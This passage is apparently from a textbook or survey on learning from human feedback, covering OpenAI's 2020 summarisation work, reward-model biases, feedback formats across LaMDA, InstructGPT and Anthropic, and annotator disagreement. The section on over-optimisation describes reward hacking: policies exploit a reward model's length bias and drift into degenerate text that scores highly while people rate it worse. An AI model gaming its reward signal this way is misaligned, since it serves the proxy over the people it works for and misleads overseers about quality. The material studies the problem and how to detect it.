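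The policies did not come to rely on copying. The researchers measured copying by counting word pairs that a summary and its post shared in the same order. They found that 46% of the larger policy's word pairs came from the post, compared with 49% for the imitation model it started from. This alone does not show that the evaluators had improved, because the 2019 policies that began with imitation had also copied very little on Reddit.

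Better evidence comes from how evaluators rated sentences copied from the posts, which no policy had written. In 2019, they almost always preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the reference summary. In 2020, they rated simple copying from Reddit posts poorly. For one post, by someone who had forgotten to give her boss her work schedule, an evaluator gave the first two sentences 7 for accuracy but only 3 overall, because they ended before the problem came up. The reference summary got 6 overall. The extracts differed in length between the two projects, but a change this large suggests that evaluators no longer considered accurate copying enough.

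### How much of the gain was length

Evaluators tended to choose longer summaries, and the policies learned to write nearly as much as the limit allowed. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, but it raises the question of whether the policies had learned anything besides writing longer summaries.

To separate length from other qualities, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula to the evaluators' choices:

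log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + c · log(length of A / length of B).

Here s is a score for each summariser, and c measures how much length matters. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves an estimate of how often A would beat a summary of the same length. With this adjustment, the larger policy's win rate against reference summaries fell from 70% to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the imitation model of the same size.

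The reward model was more strongly biased towards length than the evaluators were. The team had people make small improvements to existing summaries and then checked whether the larger reward model gave the improved version a higher reward. Overall it did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people chose the improved version (84.1%). When the improvement made a summary shorter, the reward model favoured it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. (An appendix gives slightly different figures, but the gap is similar.)

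A bias of this size matters more in training than in testing. Someone using the reward model to compare two summaries would occasionally get the wrong answer. But a policy generates about a million summaries during training, and adding a few words is an easy way to raise the reward slightly each time.

### News articles and a second look at 2019

The team also tested the policies on news articles, although all the human judgements used in training were about Reddit posts. Evaluators scored the summaries from 1 to 7.

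| Summariser | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Reddit summaries, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit summaries, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 5.25 |
| Imitation of news summaries, 6.7 billion parameters | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
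| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Human feedback on summaries of Reddit posts clearly helped the policy summarise news articles. Its summaries were nearly as good as those from a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though they were little more than half as long.

OpenAI went further and wrote that, after controlling for length, the policy's summaries scored higher than the reference summaries. Whether they did depends on the length used for the comparison. In the team's straight-line fits, 100 extra characters raised the predicted score by 0.87 points for the policy and 0.14 for the references. At 314 characters, the policy would score about 6.5 and the references 5.5. But at the policy's own average of 175 characters, the references would score about 5.3, slightly more than the policy. The claim therefore depends on the policy continuing to improve at lengths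 it almost never produced.

As in 2019, copying the first three sentences beat everything else on news. This time the researchers checked whether the evaluators were being lazy. They examined 143 judgements and found 20 in which the copied sentences had scored at least 3 points more than the reference summary. In 13 of these, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The reference summaries were originally highlights on news websites, written for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset did not include.

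The researchers concluded that the evaluators' judgements were reasonable. The copied sentences were 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for length, 5.68 against 5.54. Poor reference summaries may therefore explain part of the result that had worried OpenAI in 2019, at least for news. The earlier explanation still fits Reddit, where the references were better and evaluators turned against copying after training.

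### What the reward model had learned

The reward model could distinguish between summaries that would get nearly the same score from ROUGE, which counts matching words. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, keeping the words the same but making the wrong person do something, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

On pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, this reward model agreed with evaluators 70% of the time, while evaluators agreed with each other 71% of the time. On news summaries, the rates were 66.5% and 66.9%. Agreement was lowest on pairs of summaries from the trained policy, where the reward model agreed with evaluators 62% of the time and evaluators agreed with each other 60% of the time. People's choices therefore became a weaker guide to further improvement as the policy improved.

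The researchers also tested the reward models on artificial summaries, comparing a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller model gave the single title a higher reward 85% of the time, but the larger one did so only 58% of the time, so the larger model was not better in every way.

They also added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people describe embarrassing mistakes and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored summaries higher with the useless question than without it about two-thirds of the time. It had probably learned this from the relationship posts that dominate the dataset, many of which end by asking for advice. The larger model made the mistake only a quarter of the time.

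### When the reward rises and the summaries get worse

These weaknesses suggest that a policy could get high rewards for bad summaries. To find out how soon this happens, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalty weights β against an earlier version of their reward model. Evaluators then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

With a strong penalty, the policies stayed close to the imitation model and wrote better summaries than that model. With a weaker penalty, they moved further away and the predicted reward kept rising, but evaluators liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted. With a very weak penalty, human preference fell as the predicted reward rose.

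One of the most extreme policies had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy. Spread over 48 tokens, a divergence of 14 means that the policy's chosen tokens were typically about 1.3 times as likely as under the starting model. A divergence of 250 means that they were roughly 180 times as likely. Given a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the extreme policy produced a summary that included the words "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The summary continued in the same style and ended with a crude plea to change a policy, which also appeared in other summaries.

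The output was still related to the post. The policy had learned a style that covered the topic at great length, and the reward model's training data had no examples of people rejecting that style, because evaluators had never seen anything like it.

A policy can fall short of its predicted reward while still improving, so a shortfall is not always over-optimisation as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it. In the 2020 experiment, the summaries fell short of their predicted reward before further training started making them worse, so the gap between prediction and human judgement was an early warning.

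Finding the turning point with human evaluators is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a cheaper method, in which a "gold" reward model takes the place of people. It supplies the judgements for training a second reward model, and the researchers can then check the policy against the gold model as often as they like. They found that the gold score followed a regular curve, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives as

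R = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL.

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. R starts at 0 and at first rises almost in proportion to d, but the log term eventually brings it down. R peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to 0 when d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak, which is a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. If summaries were best at a divergence of 20, for example, the formula predicts that all the improvement would be gone by about 150.

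In the same experiments, a policy trained with the KL penalty reached a higher predicted reward than one trained without it at the same distance from the starting model, but its gold score was not measurably better. The penalty seemed only to limit how far the policy moved from the starting model, which suggests that stopping training early could have worked about as well. However, the gold scores came from a second neural network rather than people, and that network may share some of the reward model's errors.

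Optimising for ROUGE also eventually made the summaries worse. To test this without training a policy, the researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the imitation model and kept the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N*. Quality peaked after fewer samples and at a much lower level when they chose by ROUGE than when they chose by a reward model. Over-optimisation still occurred with human judgements, but the researchers could optimise further before it appeared.

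Later methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the curve above also fits the results of these methods. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length, a simple feature that a limited model can learn quickly.

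### Better labels or a bigger model

The 2020 policies clearly improved on those of 2019, but the researchers had changed the labels, the model size and the starting point at once. They did not test large models with poor labels or small models with good ones.

One commenter on the blogger nostalgebraist's long critique, *on learning to summarize*, described using OpenAI's 2019 method on music. The commenter doubted that label quality was the main cause, because they were the best possible judge of which tunes they liked and the method had still failed. They suspected that larger models needed fewer examples to learn what people wanted.

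The team's measurements support part of this. Doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, more than doubling the data did. Going from 774 million parameters to 6.7 billion is about three doublings, which would add between 5 and 6 points if the trend held. That is a substantial part of the 20-point gap between guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, and a reward model that is right about 70% of the time.

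But a larger reward model would also have learned the 2019 evaluators' preference for copied sentences more accurately. Making a model larger helps it predict evaluators' choices even when the researchers want different ones, and only better labels can correct that. The change in how evaluators treated copied Reddit sentences did not depend on any model, so the new procedure probably contributed to at least that change.

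### What the critics objected to

Four reviewers assessed the paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and their reports appear in its *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). Several complained that the method was nearly the same as in 2019. One wrote that a close relationship with evaluators could not count as a good contribution, and at first scored the paper 2. The team agreed that it had not aimed for novelty, but argued that researchers in the field usually had little contact with the crowd workers who supplied their judgements, and that this seriously hindered training on those judgements. The reviewer raised the score to 6, and NeurIPS accepted the paper for its strong results and its dataset.

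Nostalgebraist made almost the opposite objection in the comments to *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), arguing that anyone who had worked with human labels already knew that clear guidelines and close contact were important. Most researchers, in this view, used crowd workers because they couldn't afford anything better. Both objections may be partly fair. The practices were not new, but the failure of 2019 shows that well-funded researchers could also neglect them.

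#### Cost

Training the larger policy took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days, and evaluators spent thousands of hours making judgements. One reviewer pointed out that many researchers lacked the resources to do this. OpenAI acknowledged the problem but replied that a small model trained on human feedback had outperformed a much larger one trained by imitation, so using feedback took fewer resources than relying on size. Outside researchers eventually repeated the work. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an open reproduction in which quality again increased with model size, and models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

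#### The missing comparison

The most serious gap in the study is the lack of a baseline trained on summaries written by the evaluators. OpenAI paid them to judge summaries, then compared the resulting policy with one that had imitated summaries written by Reddit users. Imitation might have worked much better if the evaluators had spent those hours writing good summaries instead. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said that collecting so many summaries would have been too expensive. They expected human comparisons of outputs to have a greater advantage on tasks where writing a good example takes a lot of skill or time.

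A year later, OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) tested whether human time was better spent writing summaries or comparing them. The same trained evaluators did both tasks, working with summaries of short passages, and the researchers plotted quality against the human time each dataset had required. The two approaches were about equally good at the level of 5,000 to 10,000 written summaries. Beyond 10,000 to 20,000, adding comparisons improved the model much more than adding written summaries. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect.

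This largely answers the objection for a project as big as the one in 2020, but it also means a team with a small budget might do just as well by asking people to write summaries. The two methods can be combined, as they were in that project, where the policy was trained by imitation before it was trained on comparisons.

#### The same people trained and tested the model

Nostalgebraist also noted that the final evaluation seemed to use the same people who had supplied the training judgements. A policy trained on their preferences was very likely to please them, which gave it an advantage over the imitation model and the reference summaries.

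In the main evaluation, the researchers agreed with evaluators' choices 73% of the time, as often as evaluators agreed with each other, so the result did not depend on tastes that only the evaluators had. But the researchers had taught the evaluators what to look for, so the researchers were not independent judges either. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI kept the training process and the shared chat room but hired a separate group of evaluators who supplied no training data, to test whether a policy pleased people it had not learned from.

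#### Asking about the whole summary

Another criticism, from Nostalgebraist, was that asking evaluators to judge a whole text loses information. People can often point to the exact word that is wrong, such as "Canada" in "Paris, the capital of Canada", but reinforcement learning has to recover this from thousands of examples. Nostalgebraist argued that it would be simpler to let people mark the bad words and train the model to make those less likely.

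This would suit factual errors, and it resembles the error marking that translators later did. It would suit omissions less well, because a summary that leaves out the main point may contain no wrong words. The 2020 policy improved most on coverage, where judging the whole summary has the clearest advantage.

A conference reviewer asked whether people could rate summaries one at a time instead of comparing them. The team replied that this could work, but defended comparisons with the same arguments that Ziegler and colleagues had used. Again, the team did not test these arguments by collecting both kinds of judgement for training.

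#### Whose idea of a good summary

The researchers hired, trained and dismissed evaluators partly according to how often the evaluators agreed with them. A high agreement rate therefore shows that the evaluators had learned the researchers' standard, but not that the standard was good. The standard was also not very precise, since the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

Their instructions told evaluators to consider six qualities and to give more weight to those near the top of the list. "Essence", or how well a summary represents the post, came first and accuracy third. One post was by a woman who dreaded shopping for a wedding dress because she no longer had a mother to go with her. The first summary said that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite said, but it also covered her trouble with her bridesmaids. The second said only that she might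 cry and offend her future mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the story. Four evaluators chose the first summary and three the second.

More training might have made that vote unanimous, but only by teaching everyone to apply the researchers' priorities. Someone summarising medical records would probably put accuracy first. Later researchers have used these comparisons to study what such disagreements mean.

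Stiennon and colleagues thought it was fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, so they were comfortable using their own judgement as the standard. They wrote that for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, researchers' labels would probably be the wrong standard, and people affected by the technology should help define good behaviour and work as evaluators. Their own evaluators were a fairly narrow group by comparison. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino.

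## What evaluators are asked to do, from 2021 to 2026

An evaluator can check a summary against the post it came from, but no single standard covers the poems, code and medical advice that people request from chat assistants. Between January and April 2022, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each described an assistant trained on human judgements, and each had asked its evaluators a different question.

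### Separate labels for separate qualities

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had crowd workers judge replies from Google's LaMDA chatbot one at a time, with the conversation so far in view. The workers answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the reply was sensible, whether it was specific to the conversation and whether it was interesting. A reply had to be sensible to count as specific, and specific to count as interesting. Five people judged each reply, and at least three had to answer "yes" for it to count as having a given quality. For safety, three people checked each reply against a list of harms.

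Asking separately whether a reply was sensible and whether it was specific addressed a problem that the MILABOT team had encountered in 2017, when evaluators gave generic replies high scores. Asking only whether a reply makes sense favours dull replies. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% for sensibleness. Google's evaluators could mark such a reply as sensible but not specific.

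In training, LaMDA read a conversation, a reply and the name of a quality, and learned to predict the label, 1 or 0. The loss was −log P(label), the same kind of loss it used for predicting any other word. Google used no reinforcement learning. LaMDA wrote several candidate replies, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe and sent the one with the highest value of

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

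Suppose a bland reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.1, and a livelier one has 0.85, 0.8 and 0.5. The bland reply scores 3.15 and the livelier one 3.85, so LaMDA sends the livelier one. The researchers chose weights that worked well on all their measures. Evaluators therefore decided whether a reply had each quality, but not how much each quality counted. The labels also did not show how divided the evaluators were, since a three-to-two vote produced the same label as a five-to-zero vote.

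Google also used the predicted labels to select training examples. LaMDA scored 2.5 million turns of existing conversations, and Google trained it to imitate the 800,000 that scored well.

### Ranking up to nine answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's assistant. About 40 contractors judged answers to prompts submitted by customers. They first rated one answer at a time, giving it an overall score from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers to that prompt, between four and nine, from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

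Only the rankings trained the reward model. The ratings and yes-or-no labels were used to evaluate models, but they may also have influenced the rankings, because evaluators examined each answer for specific faults before comparing it with the others.

The contractors were judging answers to other people's requests, so they had to guess what each customer had wanted. OpenAI told them to skip prompts that were too unclear. They put helpfulness first when judging answers for training, but for the final evaluations OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks.

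### Six pairs from one ranking

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Each answer can be paired with K − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. OpenAI had rankings for 33,207 training prompts, which would make between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties. It dropped the tied pairs and used the Bradley–Terry loss for the rest, averaged over each ranking:

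L = − [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ log σ(r_w − r_l).

Here r_w and r_l are the rewards of the higher-ranked and lower-ranked answers, and σ(r_w − r_l) is the Bradley–Terry probability.

Pairs taken from a ranking are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate comparisons, because some pairs follow from others. If an evaluator puts A above B and B above C, then A is already above C. Ranking four answers gives six pairs but has only 24 possible outcomes, while six separate comparisons have 64. Nine answers give 36 pairs, but 19 well-chosen comparisons are always enough to sort them, and the other 17 pairs follow from those.

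Mistakes spread in the same way. If an evaluator overlooks a false claim and ranks the worst of nine answers first, eight pairs wrongly favour that answer. Eight different evaluators, each judging one of those pairs, would be unlikely to all miss the claim by chance.

When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, each answer appeared in up to eight different updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Training on all the pairs from one prompt together solved this. It also saved a lot of computation because the network had to process each answer only once.

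There is a formula for the probability of a whole ranking, called the Plackett–Luce model. For the order A, B, C it gives

P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)) · exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)).

The first factor is the probability of choosing A as the best of three, calculated with the same formula that OpenAI used in 2019 for choices among four texts. The second is the probability of then choosing B over C. If the three rewards are equal, each of the six possible orders has a probability of 1/6. Multiplying three Bradley–Terry probabilities instead gives each order 1/8, so the six orders add up to only 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the probability of circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which cannot occur in a ranking.

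In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that OpenAI's method and the formula for whole rankings both approach the true rewards as the number of rankings grows, but that the formula for whole rankings has less random error. Their proof assumes that evaluators rank according to the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

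### Choosing between replies to one's own question

At Anthropic, the evaluators wrote the requests themselves. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers chat with a model about anything they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. An average conversation produced about four comparisons. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, these workers knew what they had wanted from the assistant, but they didn't necessarily know whether a reply was true. They often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, although the instructions warned about invented websites.

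The buttons also recorded how strongly the worker preferred one reply. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, but the reward model still learned something about strength. For models trained only on helpfulness, the gap between two replies' predicted rewards closely matched how often workers chose the higher-scoring reply, as it should under the Bradley–Terry formula.

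In a second task, workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply at each turn. This let them explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but each conversation got steadily worse, so the data contained few examples of a good reply to a hostile request. Bai and colleagues thought this shortage made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have workers choose the better reply even when testing for harm.

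| Assistant | What the evaluator saw | What the evaluator gave | What trained the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | One reply in a conversation | Yes, no or maybe for each quality | Majority label for each quality |
| InstructGPT | Four to nine answers to a customer's prompt | Ratings, yes-or-no labels and a ranking | All untied pairs from the ranking |
| Anthropic's assistant | Two replies to the evaluator's own message | A choice and its strength | The choice, unless it was very weak |

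None of the three companies reported collecting judgements in a second format to compare the two. Later researchers did, and in their tests a "better" format can mean that people judge more consistently, that a reward model learns more, or that the final policy writes better answers.

### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and pairwise choices for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others chose the better answer in each pair or marked the two "equal". Four people judged every item, and the researchers combined the judgements of three. They then converted the ratings into choices, treating equal ratings as a tie.

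| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first answer | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second answer | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The paper's main claim is that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time, since they gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. In most of these disagreements (45% of all pairs), one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The formats picked opposite winners for only 14.2% of all pairs, but that is a third of the pairs for which both picked a winner.

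Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so some of this disagreement would have occurred without any change of format. Bansal and colleagues also found that a fourth person's comparisons matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1%, so switching both the format and the people caused no more disagreement than asking one more person the same question. Judgements combined from three people should match better than one person's, so the format may have had some effect, but probably a much smaller one than the 60% suggests.

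It is also unclear what people do differently in the two formats. According to the paper's abstract, people rated dense answers higher but chose accurate ones in comparisons. But in an example from the main text, people making comparisons preferred the denser answer and raters marked it down. A further test suggests that the main cause isn't whether people give a number or a preference. Ratings of two answers shown together contradicted ratings of the same answers shown separately for 58% of pairs, even though both used the same scale.

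Ratings and comparisons agree much better when the same people give both at the same time. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA researchers had evaluators rate two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then say which was slightly better, better or much better. Strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Some of that agreement must come from evaluators wanting to match the ratings they had just given. The comparisons still added detail, since evaluators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

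Neither project shows whether people give ratings or comparisons more consistently. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement on ratings in points and agreement on comparisons as a percentage, so the two can't be compared directly. At NVIDIA, chance-corrected agreement was higher for comparisons (0.878) than for helpfulness ratings (0.791), but only after the project excluded the pairs that evaluators disagreed about most and those with no clear winner. Before any filtering, agreement on comparisons was 0.489. The 2018 translation study found no reliable difference between the two formats.

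### What a reward model learns from each

NVIDIA's data also allowed a direct test of reward models. Three to five people judged most pairs. They couldn't call a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair. They discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, of which they used 6,766 for training.

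The researchers tried two ways of including the strength of preference m, which was 1, 2 or 3:

margin loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)
scaled loss = −m · log σ(r_w − r_l).

The margin loss pushes the rewards of the two answers further apart when the preference is strong. The scaled loss gives a strong preference more weight, as if it appeared in the data up to three times. For a strong preference (m = 3) and a reward gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. At a gap of 3, the margin loss is still 0.69, while the scaled loss has fallen to 0.15.

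All the reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities, squared error | 92.4 |
| Comparisons without strength, Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
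| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on comparisons alone differed by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. NVIDIA's researchers concluded that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the judgements, including the strength of each preference. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave the best result in the table, but the second round helped only when the loss included strength in the right way. With plain comparisons, it lowered the score from 93.0 to 92.7.

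This conclusion may partly explain why earlier tests conflicted. In the 2018 translation study, where ratings gave the better reward model, the comparisons didn't record how strong each preference was. Böhm and colleagues found a small advantage for pairs in 2019, but they had made the pairs from ratings. NVIDIA's researchers also tried converting ratings into pairs in early experiments and got poor results, which they attributed to evaluators having different expectations when rating and when comparing. A pair made from ratings can't show that one answer is better than another if both were rated 3.

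The table also bears on LaMDA's approach, since a reward model that learned all five qualities scored slightly lower than one that learned helpfulness alone. Researchers can still use separate scores for each quality to see what is wrong with an answer, but in this test those scores did not help the reward model pick the better answer.

### Strength and ties in current practice

Researchers have not settled on a way to use strength of preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes the most common practice as keeping only which answer won. Meta used a margin like the one above when it trained Llama 2, but removed it for Llama 3 after finding that the benefit shrank with scale. NVIDIA similarly found that adding the margin to newly trained comparison models brought no improvement.

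Discarding ties is also common, and it can waste a lot of work. MultiPref, a dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), has four judgements of each pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowd workers. The annotators also recorded how strong each preference was. In the version *ResponseRank* used, 26% of the judgements were ties, and *ResponseRank* ignored them in both training and testing.

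A tie does contain information, because it shows that two answers should have similar rewards. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how Nakano and colleagues kept ties by averaging the losses for the two possible choices:

L = −½ log σ(r_A − r_B) − ½ log σ(r_B − r_A).

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. It therefore pulls the rewards of tied answers together, but it can't measure whether either answer is good.

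Comparisons also can't show how much one request matters relative to another, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves with an example. Suppose one policy gives better medical advice and another tells better jokes, and the two are otherwise identical. Two people agree on which advice is better and which joke is better, so their comparisons are identical. But one cares more about medicine and prefers the first policy, while the other cares more about jokes and prefers the second. Any training method receives the same data from both people, so it has to select the same policy for both, and that policy will be wrong for one of them however many comparisons they provide.

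Ratings could in principle separate the two people if each rated bad medical advice and bad jokes on the same scale. But someone asked to rate a joke may use the full range from 1 to 5 for jokes alone, and the difference between the two people would again be lost.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, 2025) proposes a way to learn how strong evaluators' preferences are without asking for numbers. Evaluators would say which of two preferences was stronger, for example whether the difference in quality between two pieces of advice was larger than that between two jokes. The method turns the answers into a margin for each pair of texts. Policies trained this way produced better text than policies trained with other margins. The answers in these experiments came from a language model or from scores already in the dataset, so it is still unclear whether people can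 answer such questions reliably.

Evaluators are still commonly asked to choose between two answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) explains that such comparisons are simple and easy to fit to a formula for choices. These are reasons of convenience and don't depend on comparisons being more accurate. The text also lists rankings, ratings, labels for individual rules and written critiques as possible kinds of data.

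### Corrections and explanations

All three projects of 2022 also collected text written by evaluators. OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers for InstructGPT to imitate before reinforcement learning began. During its last round of data collection, Anthropic let some workers edit a reply. It assumed each edit was an improvement and recorded the edited version as preferred to the original, so the reward model could learn from it as from any other comparison. Edits affected less than 10% of the data from that round.

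Google relied much more on corrections. LaMDA often stated falsehoods fluently, so evaluators looked up its claims with a search tool, rewrote its replies to match what they found and added links to the sources. LaMDA learned to imitate both the searches and the rewritten replies. In the final tests, known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made factual claims.

Evaluators' explanations of their choices have been less useful for training. NVIDIA's evaluators had to explain in writing why they preferred an answer, and the researchers trained a model to write such an explanation before naming the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model trained to name the better answer without an explanation scored 90.0. The researchers suspected that a model could learn why one answer was better more effectively without following people's explanations. They also warned that they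 had only about 6,600 examples and that the explanations had no fixed structure.

The two results are compatible. Google's evaluators showed the policy what to write, as evaluators had in the 2016 question-answering experiment. NVIDIA gave the explanations to a model that only had to choose between two answers, and the evaluators' own choices were the most direct information for that task.

### Which format gives a better policy?

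A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which a policy that always picks the answer with the highest learned reward performs much worse than the best possible policy, no matter how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. The policy does much better if the algorithm lowers its reward estimates for answers unlike those evaluators judged. Zhu and colleagues regard measures such as OpenAI's KL penalty as one way to do this.

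Bansal and colleagues needed far more judgements to compare policies than their human evaluators had supplied, so they obtained them from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model. It provided 24,600 ratings for $150 and 46,500 comparisons for $600. They trained one reward model on each set and used each model to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then judged the chosen answers to 553 new instructions against answers from DaVinci-003, another OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points.

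| Reward model trained on | When people compared answers | When people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |
| Comparisons | +11.2 | +4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues concluded that each evaluation format favours the policy trained in the same format. Their evidence for this is weak when people rated the answers, because the ratings-trained policy led by only 0.7 points, which is well within chance for 553 instructions. When people compared answers, the policy trained on comparisons had a clear lead.

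A company that both trains and tests its assistant with comparisons may overestimate how much the assistant has improved. An 11-point gain in one format shrank to about 4 points in the other. The same effect could have exaggerated the gains of most of the assistants described here, since their developers used comparisons for both training and testing.

NVIDIA's results suggest that details of the format have little effect on the final policy. Its researchers trained three policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They trained the first without using the strength of preference, the second using it as a margin and the third using it as a weight. On Arena Hard, a test in which GPT-4-Turbo judges the answers, the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 respectively, with a margin of error of about 3 points. These differences are far too small to support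 the researchers' description of the weighted version as the best, which they took as a sign that strength matters.

The training algorithm made a much larger difference. With the same researchers' best reward model, PPO reached 58.6 on Arena Hard and REINFORCE reached 85.0, compared with 55.7 for the Llama model they started from. The REINFORCE policy wrote answers about 27% longer than that model's, but it also did best on a second test that corrects for length, so length alone probably doesn't explain its lead. No people judged these answers, however, and the researchers cautioned that GPT-4-Turbo was generally considered weaker than some of the models it was used to rank.

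## Disagreement between evaluators: error or information

Evaluators disagree about some texts however their judgements are collected, but the training algorithm still needs a target. The early projects mostly treated disagreement as error around a right answer. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, Kreutzer and colleagues averaged their evaluators' ratings, and OpenAI tried majority votes on summaries. Researchers have since argued that many split votes come from people who want different things, in which case cleaning up the data means ignoring some of those people.

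### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives a careless evaluator as much say as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to weight people differently without knowing any of the right answers. Their problem was medical: several doctors take the same patient's history and record different things. The method works in a loop:

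1. Guess the answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each person's answers with the guesses to estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to people who make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example where a two-to-one majority is probably wrong. Applied to summaries, their numbers would mean that one summary in five contains an error and that three evaluators have these habits:

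| Evaluator | Reports an error when there is one | Reports an error when there is none | Verdict on this summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Error |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Error |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | No error |

The probability that the summary has an error and receives these verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or about 0.01. The probability that it has no error and receives them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 0.08. Given these verdicts, the chance of an error is therefore 11%. It is low because the two evaluators who reported an error often raise false alarms.

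Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. It gave most sentences a confident label, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed.

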